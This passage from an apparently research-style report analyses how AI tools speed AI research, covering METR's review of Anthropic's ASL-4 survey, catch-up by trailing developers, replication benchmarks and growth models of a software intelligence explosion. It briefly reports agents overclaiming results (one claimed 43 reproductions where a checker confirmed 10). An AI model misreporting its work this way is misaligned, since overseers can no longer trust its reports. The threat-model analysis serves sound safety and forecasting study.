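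METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. According to its title and opening line, the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stronger safeguards. The main question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five respondents still gave less reassuring answers at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations but had only summaries of them. It noted that people may feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form, and that Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

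Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never answered the question directly. In fact, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review.

METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up research dramatically long before it replaced a researcher. Agents might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only set the direction. A survey could then find that AI can't replace entry-level staff even while progress was accelerating. METR recommended that Anthropic track other signs, such as how quickly its algorithms become more efficient and how much it spends on each input to research.

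METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of science. The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review's publication, but it made no redactions and let METR say throughout that the review was under way.

The later poll of 130 has some of the same weaknesses. Its sample was eight times larger and people could give a number, but they were still judging their own speed and worked for the company that makes the tool.

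### No company has isolated the literature tools

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has estimated how much its researchers gain from tools that search and summarise papers. Anthropic's poll compared its staff's total AI use with having no AI models. Its index rates whole tasks, so an agent that finds a useful paper and then spends a day implementing it receives one rating for both. OpenAI's analysis phase combines outside work with the company's own experiments, models and deployments. Globaia's summary of METR's visit covers the overall pace and gives no separate estimate for literature tools.

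OpenAI and Anthropic have the data for a better estimate of how literature search affects research speed. They can see in an agent's record when it opened a paper and what it did next, so they could compare similar tasks with and without a search. But researchers probably search more on difficult problems, which would make searching look harmful in a simple comparison. To separate the effect of searching from the difficulty of the task, a company would have to switch off search for randomly chosen tasks. No company is obliged to do this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

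### Researchers outside the laboratories

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) measures the use of ChatGPT for advanced science, based on a random sample of anonymised conversations from 2025. It counts messages that are oriented towards research and need at least graduate-level expertise to answer. The weekly average grew by about 47 percent over the year, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million, and by January 2026 about 1.3 million people a week were writing such messages.

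That comes to between six and seven messages per person per week, or about one each working day. This suggests that most people consult ChatGPT occasionally, whereas OpenAI's own researchers keep several agents running. Literature review was one of the main uses, along with coding, data analysis and mathematical reasoning. These users averaged nine requests a week for an overview of a subject, six times as many as typical users. They also sent nearly 12 times as many messages about code, so they differ from typical users more in coding than in looking things up.

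These figures cover all of the hard sciences and mathematics and do not show how many of the users develop AI. Some of the work is indirectly relevant to AI development. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician profiled by OpenAI, works on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution under given constraints, which also underlies the training of AI models. When he asked ChatGPT to schedule a baseball season in 2023, it left out constraints. By 2025 it could produce a publishable result in his field. OpenAI sells the product and chose which scientists to profile, so the profiles show what is possible but not how often it happens.

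Surveys can include people who don't use a particular company's product. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI tools at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcements. That is more than twenty times the sample behind Anthropic's February report. A larger sample reduces the influence of a few unusual answers, but respondents may be no better at judging how much faster the tools make them.

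*AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) collects 139 public repositories and 101 papers on AI systems for research, as of 10 June 2026. Developers outside the large companies can evidently get such software without building it, but it is unknown how many run it, since the collection includes benchmarks, code libraries and lists of links as well as working agents. Well over half of the repositories came from two existing lists, so the collection does not show how common research agents are. In 38 of the repositories, the software neither compares alternative results nor checks a result before accepting it.

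Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin also linked 64 of the 101 papers to at least one related repository, but those links covered only 23 of the 139 repositories. Anyone looking for this software through the papers would miss most of it. The links reflect the two researchers' judgement, and when they read seven of the papers in full, they found the linked repository mentioned in only 3 of 29 cases.

The way the two researchers made the collection is itself an example of research synthesis in AI research. A coding agent read each repository or paper and filled in a standard card with facts such as how the system selects its best result. The researchers settled disputed cases and reviewed the collection. They then checked the agent's work, which few users of such tools do. The repository cards contained 3,547 references to particular places in the code, and 3,306 of them (93 percent) pointed to a line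 that exists.

A reference can lead to a real line that does not support the claim, so the researchers also checked a sample of the agent's classifications against the code and papers. They found no contradictions in 176 checks on the four categories that mattered most to their conclusions, such as whether a program or a language model judges the results. The agent was reliable where the answer was plain in the code but made errors on harder questions, even after two people had reviewed the collection. It was wrong about which design patterns a system followed in 10 of 64 classifications, and about how long the system's cycles took in 10 of 59.

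Few people outside the laboratories could afford to use AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. At OpenAI's public prices, $600 a day would come to about $13,000 per person over a month of 22 working days. A subscription would lower the bill, and reading papers takes much less computing than running agents all day, so a university group can get most of what the literature tools offer for a small part of that sum. Using agents to write and run experiments at OpenAI's scale costs far more.

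## Withheld research and catching up by trailing developers

Almost any developer can afford literature tools, including trailing developers, whose best models are behind the current best. The tools could help a trailing developer catch up with a frontier laboratory, but only if the developer lacks something that the tools can find.

### What it takes to match a rival's result

Suppose a laboratory releases a model that can read documents ten times as long as rival models can, at the same price per page. A developer needs six things to match it.

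| What the developer needs | Where it comes from | What a synthesis tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the result is possible | The release itself | Almost nothing |
| The idea | Papers, patents, talks | Candidate methods and a comparison of them |
| The details, such as settings and the order of training steps | Appendices, code, people who have done it before | Whatever others have written down |
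| Working code | A public repository, or the developer's engineers and agents | The repository, if one exists |
| Data | Public collections, purchases, the developer's own users | Public data only |
| Computing power | Chips, owned or rented | Nothing |

Knowing that the result is possible is a large advantage. The first laboratory may have spent months on methods that failed, without knowing whether any would work. A trailing developer knows that at least one does, so it can carry on after failures that would otherwise make it give up. A synthesis tool can then shorten the list of methods to try. Here it would return the methods from the earlier question about attention, such as sharing or compressing keys and values, with the conditions under which each works.

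Literature-synthesis tools help least with data and computing power, which may matter most. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, but most of that gain might come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, papers contain less of what a trailing developer needs, because developers rarely publish their training data. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances in algorithms took a lot of computing power to develop and confirm. A trailing developer with the right idea may therefore be unable to confirm it in a small test.

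### Frontier laboratories publish less

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size, its architecture and the mix of its training data. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from that report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research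 Publications*, DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, the withheld research included work in which Google's models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is right, the published record is incomplete and biased in the models' favor, and a tool that compares models using published papers will repeat that bias.

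*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 companies out of 100 on disclosure. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

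The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change, because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team raised its standard for useful information and added new topics. Six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, did not submit reports, so the team gathered information about them by hand and had an AI agent look for anything the team had missed. A trailing developer would use a synthesis tool in much the same way to gather information about its rivals.

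### What open-weight developers still publish

Open-weight developers release the numbers that make up their trained models, so anyone can download and run them. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, and some publish their methods in detail. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the chips used (2,048 Nvidia H800s), the training compute (about 2.8 million chip-hours) and the method for compressing the keys and values that attention stores. Meituan's report on its research agent gives the effect of removing each part.

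Epoch AI's table of models shows the difference. It has training compute estimates, which Epoch rates as confident, for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some newer Chinese models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, also had no estimate in the May 2026 version, so either their developers disclosed less or Epoch had not finished its work.

Even the open reports leave gaps. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3, about $5.6 million, excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the report says little about what those runs ruled out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* points out that releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness in other respects. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the ten companies that disclosed no key information about environmental impact. But a company that does not disclose its energy use can still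 publish how it trained a model, which matters more to rivals trying to catch up.

### Why secrecy could widen or narrow the gap

Better literature-synthesis tools could widen the gap between leading and trailing AI developers if the leaders stop publishing. A leading laboratory's tools can search its private records as well as everything its followers publish. For example, OpenAI's agents can search DeepSeek's reports alongside OpenAI's own failed experiments, while DeepSeek's agents have access only to the research OpenAI has released and DeepSeek's own records.

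Companies reveal a lot about their models even when they do not publish their methods. A system card, the document in which a laboratory describes a model's tests and risks, may give the length of text the model can handle. The model's price gives a rough idea of what it costs to run. A job advertisement for engineers to write sparse-attention code suggests a research direction, and a patent or conference talk may narrow it further. Other groups also rebuild methods and publish their code. Combining this information used to take an analyst days, but an AI agent can do it in minutes.

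Suppose eight methods could explain how a rival's model handles long documents, and all seem equally likely. An agent finds three clues, each three times as likely to appear if the first method is the right one. If the clues are independent, the odds on that method rise from 1:7 to 27:7, or from 12.5 percent to about 79 percent. If all three trace back to a single rumour, they count as one clue, and the probability rises only to 30 percent. An agent that finds the same guess on ten websites may present it as well supported, so it has to trace each clue to its origin.

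The best-known quick catch-up needed little help from literature-synthesis tools. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that more thinking time improved the answers, but it did not publish the full method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, followed four months later, whereas open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. Google launched the first widely available deep-research agent only about six weeks before R1 came out, so DeepSeek must have done most of the work without one.

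### How far open models lag behind

The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect proxy for how fast trailing developers catch up, because some of them keep their weights private. It is still the gap researchers have measured most carefully.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open model so far and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the number of days between the two dates. It averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026.

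Epoch's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these samples. By this measure, the lag in 2026 is four months. If the open model's central score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

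Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but behind Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro by the stricter rule, but it probably had by the looser one, because the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap almost entirely.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do so more than closed developers. Epoch's later results, in *Open-weight models*, also show longer lags on particular skills.

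| Measure | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Judging photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows measure different things, so the table does not show that the lag doubled over the summer. The true gap may be wider than any of these figures because closed laboratories do not always release their best models. In practice, the gap may matter less than it did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike DeepSeek-R1, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

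By Epoch's average, open models match a closed model after about four months, so a paper held back for six months under DeepMind's embargo would often appear too late to help trailing developers match that model. It would still help anyone planning a later model.

Trailing developers' lag did not shrink as deep-research agents spread in 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence against the agents greatly helping them catch up, since leaders used better tools in the same period and a general speed-up could leave the lag unchanged.

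### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

A trailing developer usually has fewer chips, so it can match a result only once the result needs less computing power. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly that requirement falls. The post distinguishes catching up (reaching a known capability with less compute) from frontier progress (reaching new capabilities with a given amount of compute).

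For each level of capability, the analysis finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through them. An average across levels, using subjective weights, gives a 60-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level, and the median level gives 16-fold. After considering other evidence, MIRI settled on about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. An earlier paper found a threefold yearly reduction for pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) between 2012 and 2023.

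If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a developer with one m-th of the leader's compute can match a result after

12 × log m / log r

months. For a developer with a tenth of the compute, the wait would be:

| Yearly reduction | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 |
| 16-fold | 10 |
| 20-fold | 9 |
| 60-fold | 7 |

MIRI's estimate of the wait ranges from 5 to 40 months, which is too wide to be of much use for any particular developer. One pair of models in Epoch's table fits the fast end. Nearly six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points lower with about an eleventh of the training compute, by Epoch's estimate. But Epoch labels its GPT-5 compute figure speculative.

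The method also exaggerates in some ways. It follows the lowest compute figure at each level, so one underestimate can set the trend. Early drafts gave a 200-fold yearly reduction because two models had wrong figures. In the comments, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew his objection. He still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models train more on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks and partly because the method does not count the compute that reasoning models use when they answer. But he agreed that threefold was too low.

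The author and Shah both forecast how little compute would be needed by 29 September 2026 to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. The author predicted a 20-fold reduction in a year, and Shah's forecast implies about a 13-fold reduction. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index. The best closed model scored only 60 on the new version in June 2026, so current scores can't be used to judge the forecasts.

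The estimate does not show where the savings come from, which is an important limit for a trailing developer. It deliberately includes models that learned from other models' outputs, on the grounds that developers will use them. Better data, new algorithms, chips that do more for the same price, and ideas found in the literature could each produce the same slope if they let a developer train with less compute.

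 Better chips usually fail that condition, because the analysis counts calculations and not money.

### Rebuilding published work in code

Finding a method is only useful if the developer can make it work. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent at the time earned 21 percent of the marks. The best average score in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) was 33.7, against at most 22.6 for simpler agents on the same model. A different model graded the 2026 attempts, so the two years' scores are only roughly comparable.

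In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much reproducing a paper's results depends on what its authors release. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, set one result from each for AI agents to reproduce, and gave every agent more computing time than they thought it needed. They had another model check the logs rather than rely on the agents' reports.

| What the authors released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
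|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41 percent |
| Code and data, no weights | 27 percent |
| No code | 15 percent |

In a larger sample of the conference's papers, 33 percent fell into the first group, 44 percent into the second and 13 percent into the third. Weighted by those shares, the strongest single agent would reproduce about 30 percent of the papers it could attempt. A frontier laboratory's unpublished method is harder to reproduce than the papers in any of these groups, because there is no paper to start from.

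Failed attempts used 29 percent of their computing allowance on average, so computing power did not hold the agents back. The most common mistake was to write code for the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful runs usually started from the authors' own program. The agents also judged their own work unreliably. One claimed 43 successes, but the checker confirmed 10.

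Each attempt cost about $12, so a trailing developer could try thousands of small published results for less than one engineer's salary. It would then have to determine which successes were real. The experiments were also small, using at most 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip by the team's estimate, so a success would not show that the method works in a large model.

Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost. UniPat AI tested the latest versions in *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), but on 93 tasks drawn mostly from other sciences, such as photonics and chemistry. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 14 percent of them and earned 59 percent of the marks on average. The agents often built and ran a plausible simulation but failed to show that it supported the paper's claim.

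Training can make agents better at replicating research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, to recreate figures that they had removed from papers. The model directs OpenAI's Codex, which writes the code. On test papers from other fields, this agent scored about 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent higher than Codex alone. The team's own AI judge gave the scores, though human experts largely agreed where its scores showed a clear advantage. A trailing developer could copy this approach, but the agent still depends on a frontier company's coding tool.

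Synthesis tools contribute most directly by recovering details that papers leave out. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides these into three kinds: steps that authors skip because readers know the earlier work, skills that come from running the code and watching it fail, and habits that a whole field shares. To reproduce a paper, the study's agent reads the code behind the work that the paper cites and marks each component as reusable, adaptable or new. It then runs and repairs its version, and looks for common practices across groups of similar papers. On 40 recent papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10 percent on average.

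An agent that compares the code of related projects can recover a step that one company withheld, so a single company's secrecy has less effect. This works only while enough of those projects publish their code. If a whole group of companies working on the same method stopped publishing, the agent would have nothing to compare.

### Autoscience

Autoscience, a start-up, sells AI agents that read public papers, connect to a customer's machine-learning tools and run experiments to improve the customer's models. Semafor reports that the company raised $14 million from General Catalyst, Toyota Ventures and Perplexity Fund. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, says that a person struggles to read 10 papers a week, while AI systems can read 17,000 and pick out the relevant ones.

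Reading 17,000 papers in full would take more than 200 million tokens at about 12,500 tokens each, so such a system would more likely skim most of them and study a few. The 17,000 figure also doesn't measure how many of the chosen papers improved a customer's model, which is what the customer pays for.

Many customers for a service like Autoscience's would be ordinary companies with a particular modelling problem, such as detecting fraud. They are further behind the literature than any AI developer, and most of what they need is already public, so an agent that reads papers and then runs experiments could bring them large gains. A developer a few months behind OpenAI has probably already read the same papers, and the knowledge it lacks is in OpenAI's private records. Autoscience may therefore do more to spread known methods through the economy than to help trailing developers catch up.

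### Other ways to catch up

Trailing developers can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on the answers. They can copy some of the stronger model's abilities this way without learning how the rival produced them, so distillation can shorten the lag even when the rival publishes nothing. A laboratory can try to block distillation by restricting access to its model, but others can still learn from any papers it publishes.

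Developers can gain unpublished knowledge by hiring, including which experiments failed. Google DeepMind's experience shows that secrecy alone does not keep a company ahead. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes prominent departures and a Gemini model that missed three release dates, while the company lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. Throughout this period, DeepMind had its private records, reported limits on publication and Google's computing power.

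More chips shorten the lag because a developer can match a result without waiting as long for the method to need less compute. If the compute needed falls 20-fold each year, the formula above implies that a developer that goes from a tenth of the leader's compute to a fifth cuts its wait from about nine months to six and a half.

A synthesis tool would have a much smaller effect. Suppose a four-month lag consists of three weeks to work out the method, five weeks of small experiments and nine weeks to train and release the model. A tool that halves the first stage would save about ten days. Epoch's estimate of the lag changes by two months depending on the statistical rule used, so a ten-day saving would not show up in it. The tool could save more if it also prevented failed experiments, but that would be just as hard to see in the average.

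Researchers could get better evidence by tracking individual techniques. They could record when a laboratory first announced a result, what it disclosed, and when each trailing developer matched it, then compare the delays before and after literature-synthesis tools became common. If the tools help mainly by finding published details, delays should have shrunk most for results with a full paper. If the tools can also reconstruct methods by combining fragments of information, delays should also have shrunk for results whose methods were kept secret. Trailing developers' internal records would show whether they ran a search before making the change that let them match the result.

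A controlled test would give clearer evidence of whether synthesis tools help trailing developers catch up. A laboratory could take a method it had withheld for six months and give agents only the sources that were public before the method's release. Half of the agents would have a synthesis tool and half would have a short fixed reading list, with the same coding tools and chips. In the benchmarks so far, Salunkhe and colleagues varied what authors had released, and Falck and colleagues varied the model and its training. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of trailing developers, or of agents standing in for them, with and without literature tools.

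## Partial automation in models of AI progress

Amdahl's law applies to one project at a time. Over several years, improvements in AI also get harder to find, while better AI systems help researchers find them. Economists study both effects with growth models, which describe AI progress in a few equations. A literature tool slightly changes one parameter in these equations.

### The research production function

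The models track software quality, A, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If better methods halve that requirement, A doubles. For models that predict text as well as GPT-2 did in 2019, A rose about 700-fold by 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

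The usual equation for its growth is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which software quality improves, and R is research input, the combined compute and thinking that go into research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra input. At λ = 1, twice the input brings twice the progress. Below 1 it brings less, because teams repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A makes this easier to see:

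growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If both exponents are 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless research input also doubles. The economist Charles Jones proposed a growth model of this form in 1995. Later studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors found that steady progress takes ever more research effort.

Research input combines K, the compute available for experiments, with L, the thinking labour of people and AI systems:

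R = (a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, for example when a team designs smaller experiments that answer the same question. When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, because a team still has to run its tests however well it thinks. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

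### What a modest tool changes

The table gives research input after AI tools multiply the output of labour, assuming that compute and labour have equal weight, the supply of compute stays the same, and K, L and R all start at 1.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

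A tool that makes researchers 20 percent more productive raises research input by 9 or 10 percent in every column. For small changes, the gain is roughly labour's weight times the increase in labour, or half of 20 percent here. People who disagree about compute bottlenecks can therefore agree on how much a modest tool helps, unless they think labour can hardly replace compute at all. The gain falls to 6 percent at σ = 0.1, and at σ = 0 extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

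For a modest tool, labour's weight matters more than σ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies spend their research money efficiently, the effect of a small increase in an input depends on its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With labour weighted at one third, the 20 percent tool raises research input by about 6 percent.

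A gain like this speeds up the developer's progress only temporarily, because better software makes further improvements harder to find, and the growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level. The developer keeps a lead equal to the time research input would have taken to grow by the same amount anyway. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples every year, so a one-time gain of 10 percent gives a lead of about a month, and a gain of 6 percent gives about three weeks.

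The disagreement about σ has its largest effect at the bottom of the table. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs. It divides the text OpenAI could generate in a day, about 10 trillion tokens, by the roughly half a million tokens that models use on a research task of up to eight hours. With a tenfold margin of error either way, this gives the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, whereas frontier laboratories now employ thousands. If these AI researchers multiplied labour by 1,000, research input would double at σ = 0.5 and rise 266-fold at σ = 2.

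### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration when AI systems can speed it up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The growth rate of A is R^λ / A^β, so it rises only if better software increases R^λ by more than it increases A^β. Let e be the percentage by which research input rises when A rises by 1 percent. The condition is then

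(λ/β) × e > 1

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the return to research effort. If AI systems do all the research and compute for experiments never runs short, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input then doubles too, so e is 1 and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Under partial automation e is smaller, so r has to be larger. If a 1 percent improvement in software raises research input by only 0.1 percent, r has to exceed 10.

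Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how a fixed supply of research compute changes the condition for accelerating progress under full automation. If σ is above 1, r above 1 is still enough. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's weight counts, and the condition becomes (1−a) × λ > β. If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. A constant number of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

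The condition also distinguishes a one-time gain from a feedback loop. A literature tool that never improves raises research input once and leaves e unchanged. Tools that run on language models improve as the models do, but their contribution to e may be small. If every doubling of software quality let them raise research input by another 1 percent, they would add about 0.014 to e.

### Estimates of the return to research

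Forethought's work on this question starts from AI systems that can do all AI research, so it leaves out the present, in which tools do part of the work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that such systems could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster without additional compute. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combines four main quantities: the initial speed-up when such systems arrive, the returns to software research (r), the distance between current software and its limits, and the losses from adding more labour in parallel.

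Davidson's 2023 model covers the period of partial automation. He split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute (compute multiplied by software quality) it would take to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. The model's forecasts depend heavily on its inputs. It predicted human-level general AI in 2040 with his original settings, but points to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

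Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the 22-author paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, which puts numbers on the argument. It uses estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the ranges with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

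Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Under full automation, the growth rate then rises with A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the previous one. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That timetable depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same and progress would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. The λ estimate of 1.40 is also doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in each area, during years when compute was also growing quickly.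 Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from extra compute, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimate of r too high. Omitting other factors, such as improvements made after a model's main training run, could make it too low.

The 17-month calculation also leaves out limits on compute and data. If compute and labour had equal weight and σ = 1, the effective value of λ would halve to 0.70. This is less than β, so progress would not sustain itself.

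### Estimates of how well labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from companies' spending. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily substitute for each other.

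They then replaced research compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. A new method may need testing near the size of the latest models, and each test takes more compute as those models grow. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The two results differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier experiment became more expensive.

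The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute in every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research compute. The headcounts also include product and operations staff.

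To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change. In the table above, twice the labour raises research input by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent at σ = 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the answers much better.

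### Coding and research taste as separate skills

In the equations so far, labour is a single quantity, so a tool that writes code faster is interchangeable with one that picks better experiments. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, separates coding from research taste, the skill of picking good experiments. Automating coding lets a project run experiments faster, while automating research taste gets more out of each experiment.

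The model has three stages. AI systems first learn to replace a project's entire coding staff, then match the best human researcher's taste, and finally improve themselves without people. Gains in coding matter progressively less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest simulated explosions therefore usually come from taste alone, when it improves quickly enough in AI systems to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The modellers prefer this approach to Davidson and Houlden's, which relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AI systems reach the same performance.

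The AI Futures Project also lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. In significant part because of this change, its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

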